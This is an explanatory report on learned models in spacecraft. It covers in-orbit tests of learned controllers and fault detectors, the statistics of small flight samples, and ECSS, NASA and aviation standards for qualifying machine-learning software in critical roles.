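Giving the monitor an independent sensor can reduce missed hazards, but the benefit is limited by conditions that disable both sensors. A lidar, for example, could check the site that a camera-based network has chosen, and it would not mistake a shadow for level ground. Suppose that in clear conditions the network misses 2% of hazards and the lidar check misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the time. But if dust blinds both sensors in 1% of cases, the combined miss rate rises to about 1.1%, and improving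 the sensors' performance in clear conditions could not bring it below 1%.

If the lander may use only sites that conventional software accepts using an independent lidar, the network only chooses among those sites, and most of the safety case rests on the conventional software. That is a reasonable design when the lidar works well. In heavy sensor noise, however, the conventional method that Tomita and colleagues tested rejected nearly all the safe ground, so a lander limited to the sites it accepted would gain little from the network.

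## Which learned systems have been tested in flight, and what did the flights show?

Learned controllers have turned a satellite in orbit and flown a robot inside the International Space Station, and a learned fault detector has run on board a satellite. The flights of learned controllers were short and had a simple safeguard or a conventional controller as backup. None of these flights tested recovery from a deliberately introduced fault, and there is no public evidence that a learned model has steered a landing on the Moon or Mars.

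### A fault detector on OPS-SAT

ESA used OPS-SAT, the CubeSat that supplied the data for one of the telemetry benchmarks, to test new software in orbit. In 2022, the Polish company KP Labs built an anomaly detector using the satellite's real telemetry. According to ESA's *On-Board Anomaly Detection From The Ops-Sat Telemetry Using Deep Learning*, the project also deployed its detector on board a satellite. The project covered only detection, so the model would have had only an advisory role.

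KP Labs' *OPS-SAT* describes a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for detecting anomalies, and gives its accuracy as 95.7%. It is unclear whether this figure was measured in orbit or on recorded telemetry. Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. If 2% of telemetry segments are anomalous, a program that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate. To judge the detector's performance in flight, engineers would need to know how long it ran, how many alarms it raised and how many of those were correct.

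### Planning paths on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm on each side, that uses electric fans to fly inside the space station. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a test on 13 February 2025 in which a neural network helped plan Astrobee's paths.

A conventional planner starts with a rough path, usually a straight line, and improves it step by step until it meets the limits on speed, thrust and distance from obstacles. The network only replaced that rough path with a better first guess. A bad guess could waste time, but the planner still had to enforce every limit, so the network had very little authority.

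The table shows the average planning time with each kind of first guess.

| Type of path | Straight-line guess | Learned guess |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

The obstacles existed only in software. When they were unfamiliar, the network's guess often went straight through them, and the planner had to repair it. Banerjee and colleagues state that the network's guess and the straight-line guess led to the same final path. But for familiar obstacles, the final paths had an average objective value of 0.39 when the planner started from the network's guess and 0.57 when it started from the straight line (lower is better), so some of them must have differed.

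The robot flew 18 trajectories in a four-hour session while operators on the ground stood by to take control. It sometimes lost track of its position in parts of the station with few visual landmarks, so the team added a way to abort a flight. The team does not report how often it used this option.

### A missed docking

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory gave a network direct control of an Astrobee robot in an experiment called APIARY, reported in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). The network received the robot's speed, rotation rate and distance from its goal, and set the force and torque. The robot's ordinary software still estimated its position and worked out how to drive the fans.

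In about seven minutes, the robot attempted eight manoeuvres, including undocking, two 20-degree turns and two dockings. The first docking failed. An on-board check detected that the position error was too large and switched to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground had lost contact. The team could not determine why the first attempt failed but suspects an error in the robot's position estimate.

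The failure gave the safeguard a real test, and the safeguard worked. A failure was also not surprising. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, an account of the same flight, report that the network reached its goal in about 92% of simulated runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in eight attempts is

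1 − 0.92⁸ = 49%

A run counted as a success if the robot ended within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its goal. Even with these loose limits, a network whose training did not progress from easy tasks to hard ones succeeded in only about 10% of runs. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that the learned controller performed worse than the ordinary one. They compared the learned controller's published flight data with a simulation of the ordinary controller, not with a second flight.

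### Turning a satellite

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first satellite that a learned controller turned in orbit. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and comes from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. The LeLaR network set the torque of InnoCube's three reaction wheels once a second. An earlier project tried to put a learned controller on OPS-SAT, but Lu and colleagues note that it tested only the software, its timing, and wheel commands that did not respond to the satellite's motion.

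On 30 October 2025, LeLaR rotated InnoCube for the first time, taking 114 seconds to settle it within 1 degree of its target on every axis. The team then retrained the network for tighter safety limits. In two experiments that December, each no longer than 15 minutes, the retrained network settled the satellite within 1 degree in all 13 manoeuvres, compared with 5 of 13 for InnoCube's default controller.

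This doesn't show that learned control is better, because engineers had designed the default controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. It settled every time when the team relaxed the limit to 2 degrees. The satellite also measured its direction with gyroscopes alone, which track how far it has turned since the start of a manoeuvre. Any gyroscope drift would have changed the satellite's true direction without showing up in the results.

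The safeguard followed the European safety-cage design. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel exceeded its speed limit, the software would switch off the learned controller and leave the satellite idle. This never happened, but InnoCube could have idled safely because its solar panels supply enough power even when it tumbles.

The wheels also had two problems in flight that the simulation had not included. They could take up to 20 seconds to respond after switching on, and they sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speeds. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite settled once the wheel was working again. This is encouraging evidence about brief faults, but a permanent wheel failure is much harder to handle.

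### Choosing tasks for a constellation

On 24 August 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite owned by NOVI Space. The satellite led a group of six, five of them virtual. Hivemind balanced requests for images against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Over 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands from Hivemind, or about one every eight minutes.

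A separate program called SAFE, from the company Sedaro, approved each command. It uses an onboard simulation of the spacecraft to predict what a command would do. Sedaro had announced earlier that SAFE ran on a NOVI satellite six months after the company began work on the idea.

Shield AI does not give the dates of the flight or say whether Hivemind relied on a learned model, so the test may not belong in this record. It also doesn't disclose how many commands SAFE rejected, so we can't tell whether Hivemind's proposals were mostly sound or SAFE had to block many of them.

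### From simulation to orbit

Engineers can't fully trust software until it has flown, which makes them reluctant to fly it for the first time. The October 2026 framework from Hobbs and colleagues addresses this problem by testing software in stages, with more real equipment at each stage. The team applied it to the CubeSat whose network chose where to point while avoiding the Sun. That network had less authority than LeLaR because it only set pointing targets, and a conventional controller turned the satellite toward them.

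The first tests use a simple simulation based on textbook equations. It runs fast enough for thousands of trials, including searches for the starting conditions most likely to make the controller fail. A more detailed simulation then adds effects such as a wheel reaching its maximum torque.

Next, the controller runs on the flight processor while another computer simulates the spacecraft. Each command has to change the simulated motion, which then determines the controller's next input. A test with recorded data would show that the software runs, but not how its commands affect the spacecraft's motion. The CubeSat team ran ten of these simulated tests and found that the network was sending new targets too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that the calculation of those targets contained an error.

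Hobbs and colleagues ran eight hardware tests using the satellite's real control board and reaction wheels. Engineers can also introduce faults at this stage, such as a broken sensor, to see how the controller reacts. The team has not yet done so, although this would be the most relevant test for fault handling.

Other tests reproduce a spacecraft's movement in a laboratory. On NASA's air-bearing table, for example, an Astrobee robot floats over a 2-metre granite surface with almost no friction. It can slide in two directions and turn about one axis, which covers only three of the six ways it can move in orbit. Before the APIARY flight, the learned controller moved the robot 30 cm across this table. The robot drifted sideways and rotated slightly, as it had in simulation.

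*Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates* (2024) used small drones as stand-ins for satellites, but it tested learned docking only with simulated drones. Drones can move in three dimensions and are useful for testing how noise affects a controller. If 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a drone that is 1 cm off course represents a spacecraft that is 10 metres off course. But drones also have to counteract gravity and air resistance.

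The CubeSat team skipped the movement tests because their network did not process images or other raw sensor data. A lander that uses a camera to detect rocks would need those tests.

### How much do a few successes prove?

If a controller fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

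p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

LeLaR's 13 successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five, and APIARY's single failure in eight attempts with a rate of up to 47%. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 473.

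A satellite could realistically complete 299 pointing trials. InnoCube completed seven manoeuvres in 15 minutes, so it would need 43 such sessions. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and manoeuvres in the same session are not independent. Suppose a wheel problem occurs on one day in ten and spoils every manoeuvre that day. The chance of not encountering the problem is 90% if all seven manoeuvres take place on one day, but 48% (0.9⁷) if they take place on seven different days.

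The trials must also represent the conditions in which engineers will use the controller. Three hundred turns by a healthy satellite would provide almost no evidence of how the controller would handle a failed wheel. Landing systems are even harder to test in flight, because each mission provides only one trial.

### Using flights to check the simulator

This arithmetic matters less if the main purpose of a flight test is to check that the parts work together and that the simulation is accurate. If the simulation is accurate, engineers can use it to run the thousands of trials they need to estimate the failure rate.

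The CubeSat flight supports this argument. For most of the test, the satellite's orientation was within 5 degrees of the simulated orientation, and the largest differences came just after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues ran the simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. This is a fair check of the physics, but it is easier than predicting the result beforehand. They do not name the satellite or give the flight date, and they leave the performance of its safety limits to a later paper.

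On InnoCube, LeLaR pointed about as accurately in orbit as in simulation, but it took an average of 75 seconds to settle instead of 42. The slow and unresponsive wheels probably account for part of the difference. The extra 33 seconds did InnoCube no harm, but a lander close to the ground would not have that much time to spare. Engineers therefore need to check that a simulator accurately predicts the quantities that matter for the task, which for a lander include timing.

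Both Astrobee teams had or suspected problems with the robot's position estimates, which neither team's network produced. Simulations that give a controller its exact position will miss such failures, however well they model the robot's motion.

A simulator that accurately models a healthy spacecraft may still model a damaged one inaccurately. Engineers could check this by switching off a wheel in orbit and comparing the satellite's motion with the simulation. InnoCube would be a reasonable candidate because it can tumble without running out of power. Switching off one of its three wheels would also create the two-wheel control problem that El Hariry and colleagues have so far studied only on the ground.

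## Do space standards allow learned models in critical roles?

European guidance covers learned models whose failure could end a mission, but excludes those whose failure could kill someone if there is no backup to prevent it. The guidance isn't binding, and as of mid-2026, ECSS had not published a standard for machine learning. Each project therefore has to agree with its customer on how much evidence is enough.

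### How conventional flight software qualifies

ECSS revised its two main software standards in April 2025. The first covers software engineering, from defining the requirements to maintaining the finished program (ECSS, 2025). The second, *Software product assurance* (2025), sets the quality requirements. A project can drop or adapt individual requirements, which engineers call tailoring.

Suppose the requirement is "detect a stuck sensor within two seconds" and the software reads an accelerometer ten times a second. A programmer writes a counter that goes up by one whenever a reading equals the previous one and resets to zero when it differs. The software raises an alarm when the counter reaches 15, which takes 15/10 = 1.5 seconds and leaves half a second for the rest of the chain.

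A traceability table links the requirement to the counter, to the number 15 and to a test that freezes the sensor and times the alarm. Reviewers can follow the links in both directions, so they also notice code that has no matching requirement.

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. For fault recovery on human-rated spacecraft, NASA recommends a strict kind called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alarm requires three conditions: the sensor is on, a counter has reached 15, and the spacecraft is manoeuvring. Testers need four cases, one with all three conditions true and three with a single condition false. If the programmer forgot to check for a manoeuvre, the case without one would raise a false alarm and expose the mistake.

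*Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025), a presentation from the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, describes three levels of checks, which become stricter as the possible harm grows. Software whose failures are recoverable needs only ordinary development and testing. More critical software also needs analysis by an outside team, and at the highest level that team examines the design and code in depth.

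### Where the trail ends in a neural network

If a neural network replaces the counter, taking recent readings and returning a score for "stuck", nothing in the code corresponds to the two seconds any more. The program just multiplies and adds in loops, and the same loops could run a network that detects rocks. The alarm's timing depends on thousands of weights acting together, and a reviewer can't point to the ones that set it.

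If the customer later shortens the limit to one second, a programmer can change the 15 to 5 and repeat the affected tests. The network's developers would have to retrain it and, because retraining could change every weight, repeat the tests for all its other requirements.

Code coverage is even less useful, because full coverage can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. A single input runs nearly every line of a network's code, whether the weights are trained or random.

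ECSS lists neuron coverage as a substitute, which measures the share of units that at least one test input switches on. This measure can also be misleading. In the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate proofs, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5 switches on both units, so a single test gives 100% neuron coverage but leaves three of the four on-off combinations untried.

Engineers can still trace a requirement to a description of the operating conditions, then to data for those conditions, and finally to test results. Because the tests measure a rate, the requirement has to include one, such as "detect at least 99% of stuck sensors within two seconds", with the sensor types, noise levels and manoeuvres stated. Supporting that requirement would again take about 300 independent cases without a miss.

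Traceability, though, shows only that engineers built what the requirement specified, not that the method finds the faults that occur in flight. The counter would be fully traceable and still miss a stuck sensor with noise in its signal, because consecutive readings would differ.

### Four categories of criticality

ECSS ranks the consequences of a failure as catastrophic, critical, major or minor. It assigns software to a category from A to D based on those consequences and on whether the spacecraft has an accepted backup.

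| Category | Worst consequence without a backup | Worst consequence with an accepted backup |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of life | – |
| B | Critical, such as loss of the mission | Catastrophic |
| C | Major degradation of the mission | Critical |
| D | Minor | Major degradation of the mission |

The backup can be hardware, an operating procedure or other software. Backup software takes the category that the main software would have had without it. A learned controller whose failure could kill a crew can therefore be category B if category A software is ready to prevent the accident. The safety cage uses the same principle, and its conventional software must meet the stricter verification requirements.

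Category A software already flies, and more is in development. *Advances in Category-A Flight Software Production and their Application to I-HAB* (Arregi, 2025) describes work on software for a module designed to house astronauts.

Under these definitions, a detector that only advises operators would usually be category D. It would move to a higher category if operators stopped checking the telemetry themselves and relied on the detector to find serious faults.

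A detector that triggers recoveries could end a mission, for instance by switching off healthy reaction wheels. That makes it category B, or C if there is an accepted backup. The backup has to cover false alarms as well as missed faults. Astrone KI's conventional checks cover only missed faults, because they can't stop an unnecessary recovery.

A landing network on a robotic mission is category B, because a crash ends the mission. It could be category C only if it had a backup that works in the last seconds, when operators on Earth are too far away to help. On a crewed lander, the network would be category A, or B if a pilot or category A software could take over in time. Hazard detection is the hardest case, because a command to land on a boulder the network missed may not break any limit that a backup can check.

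The boundary between categories A and B is less clear than it looks in the table. ECSS's safety rules also list "loss of system" as catastrophic, and Petrucci places any "mission-critical failure" in category A. On a strict reading of either, a robotic lander's guidance software would be category A. A project would need to settle the category early, because the European guidance covers nothing above category B.

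### What the European handbook recommends

ECSS published its machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning. It has a short passage on reinforcement learning, but contains little guidance on testing the reward used to train a controller like Gaudet and colleagues' Mars lander.

The advice is that developers should first write down the conditions in which the model has to work, called its operational design domain, and check that the data cover them, including the worst cases. For a camera, the data might need to include every light level from full sun to deep shadow. With fewer than 10,000 examples, a common split is 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. With more than a million examples, 1% is enough for the test. Developers should use the test set only once and keep artificially altered examples out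 of it.

These percentages work better for plentiful data than for rare faults. The two missions in ESA's benchmark together have fewer than 150 anomalies, so a 10% test set would contain fewer than 15, even if it included millions of readings.

For training, ECSS recommends trying the simplest suitable model first and comparing it with experts or existing software. It also offers a rule of thumb based on the F1 score, which gives precision P and recall R equal weight:

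F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ECSS rates a score above 0.9 as very good and says developers should discard a model that scores below 0.8, but it adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. For example, the detector Pruned Telemanom would be rated very good or discarded depending on whether it has to flag planned changes as well as anomalies. On Mission 1's six channels, its F1 score works out at about 0.93 for anomalies alone and 0.60 when planned changes are included.

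ECSS's list of tests includes scoring difficult cases separately and testing with unfamiliar inputs, added noise, deliberately deceptive inputs and flipped bits. ECSS also recommends care with formal proofs and suggests confirming their conclusions by sampling.

The failure analysis is more like conventional engineering because it treats the model as a black box. Engineers work out how the rest of the spacecraft would be affected if the model failed to run, gave a wrong answer, or gave a correct answer at the wrong time. They do the same for missing inputs, out-of-range values, and numbers in the wrong format.

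For the stuck-sensor network, a wrong answer could take a healthy accelerometer out of use, and a late answer could leave a lander steering by a frozen reading. ECSS recommends considering protection, such as a safety cage, against any failure with critical or catastrophic effects. Engineers can analyse these effects without understanding the network's weights, which is a great advantage. But the analysis can't show how often wrong answers will occur, so they still need tests for that.

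ECSS recommends that, after launch, operators monitor the model, keep earlier versions and do any retraining on the ground. They can run a new model alongside the old one and compare their outputs before giving the new one control. Such a trial can last years on a satellite but only one descent on a lander.

All of this is advice, so a supplier who ignores the handbook doesn't break an ECSS requirement, though a customer can make parts of it compulsory in a contract. ECSS wrote that other space agencies hadn't finished standards for AI either, and that it was "up to each project to define its own standards".

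### A European standard in preparation

ECSS plans a standard on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, which could turn such advice into requirements. ECSS included it in charts issued in March 2025 (ECSS, 2025) and still marked it as "in production or planned" that October (ECSS, 2025). It was not among the 69 active documents on ECSS's *Space engineering* page in mid-2026.

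ECSS's *News archive*, which runs to November 2025, lists no public review of a draft machine-learning standard. After public review closed, ECSS took five months to publish its security standard and more than two years to publish the latest revision of its main software standard. The machine-learning standard could take that long even with a draft ready.

ESA is working with KP Labs and Airbus on methods for verifying machine learning. The team plans to write a verification plan, build software to carry it out and try it on three uses: vision-based navigation, anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, and Earth observation. It hopes to extend the handbook and move toward an industry-wide standard. The first two uses are close to landing and fault detection, so the results should show which of the handbook's recommendations work in practice. So far, the project's website lists only its aims.

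### NASA's rules and the work in aviation

NASA's HR-37 requires the spacecraft to be able to isolate and recover from faults that would otherwise be catastrophic, but does not prescribe a technique. The accompanying guidance suggests limit checks as well as "predictive models and trend analysis" based on past telemetry, which could include a learned detector.

The evidence it recommends suits conventional code better than neural networks. It recommends that developers link each critical fault to its requirements, keep the code simple and test every detection and recovery path with the strict coverage method described above. Independent reviewers should also inject faults and check the response. Fault injection works just as well on a neural network, because testers only need to observe what the spacecraft does, but code coverage and complexity limits reveal almost nothing about the network's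 weights.

NASA's wider software rules, NPR 7150.2 and NASA-STD-8739.8, also call for software to manage faults. Using a learned model to meet them raises the same question of what should replace code review.

ECSS took many of its definitions, including the operational design domain, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA divides AI into three levels: systems that assist a person, systems that work with a person, and more autonomous systems. The EASA guidance cited by ECSS covers only the first level. It therefore applies to a detector that advises operators, but not to one that triggers recoveries or to a network that lands a spacecraft by itself.

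In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group on AI in aviation, which grew to more than 500 members. The group first published a list of concerns, then began work on a development and certification standard, ARP6983 or ED-324. The ECSS handbook, published in November 2024, still gave 2023 as the planned date for the standard.

Some of aviation's methods will be hard to apply to spacecraft even when the standard is complete. A typical aviation target is less than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without such an event, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of separate parts and backups. A learned model has no established failure rate to use in that calculation, and a lander has less room for backups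 than an airliner.

### Adapt the standards, write new ones or keep learned models out?

One option is to adapt the existing standards. PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023), a study for ESA led by the company GMV, proposed changes to ECSS's rules. The consortium found no need to significantly change how ECSS assigns criticality, but it added separate development stages for the data and the model, each with its own milestones and documents.

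For highly critical software, the consortium's method would require both formal proof and tests, and would put the model in a safety cage. For less critical software, simulation and testing would be enough. But when the consortium tried the available proof tools, it found that they suited only particular kinds of network, were awkward to use and didn't scale to industrial problems. The most critical models would therefore need evidence that engineers often can't produce. The consortium had not yet applied its method to a real case, and ECSS has since revised the two main software standards.

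Petrucci's gap analysis is a better argument for new rules. Independent reviewers of conventional software examine the requirements, design and code. Petrucci argues that these reviews only partly transfer to a learned model, whose reviewers also need to look for bias and gaps in the data, test deceptive inputs and measure the effect of radiation, none of which they can do by reading the code.

Petrucci's proposed method, Aerosafe, would add these checks to ECSS's existing reviews, a compromise between adapting the old rules and replacing them. Category C models would need basic testing and documentation. For category B, an independent team would also check the data and the model. Category A would require formal proof, redundancy and continuous monitoring. Petrucci lists rare cases, changes in the data and the cost of formal proof as unsolved problems, and they are most serious in category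 A.

There is also a case for keeping learned models out of critical functions until better evidence exists. ECSS considers its current software requirements unsuitable for verifying such models in critical applications, and advises that developers can generally avoid machine learning where equations describe the problem. That advice is a strong argument against learned landing guidance, because the equations of motion are well known and conventional guidance works. The argument is weaker for hazard detection with a noisy lidar, where the conventional method rejected nearly all the safe ground. Keeping the model out also carries a safety risk if the conventional software misses more faults.

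Applied to the three main uses, these positions would lead to roughly the following demands.

| Use | Adapt existing standards | Write new rules | Keep models out of critical functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that advises | Tests on recorded telemetry and in simulation | Tests, plus records of the data and model versions | The same tests, plus evidence that operators still make their own checks |
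| Detector that triggers recovery | Fault-injection tests, proofs of key properties and a safety cage | Independent checks of the data and model, with results for each type of fault | Agreement from a conventional check before any recovery starts |
| Landing network | Proofs, simulated landings, a safety cage and redundancy | All of these, plus independent checks of the terrain data and simulator | Conventional software in control, with the network only recording what it would have done |

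The positions barely differ on a detector that only advises, so engineers have little reason to wait for a new standard before using one. For a detector that triggers recovery, adapting the existing standards looks reasonable if every stored response is reversible and conventional software can block the harmful ones. Engineers can then limit the damage from a wrong answer without explaining the model's weights.

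Even with a list of approved techniques, the customer for a landing network still has to set an acceptable crash rate and decide how closely the simulator must match a real descent. Until standards settle those questions, two suppliers could follow the same handbook and produce the same documents, yet fly landers with very different chances of crashing.
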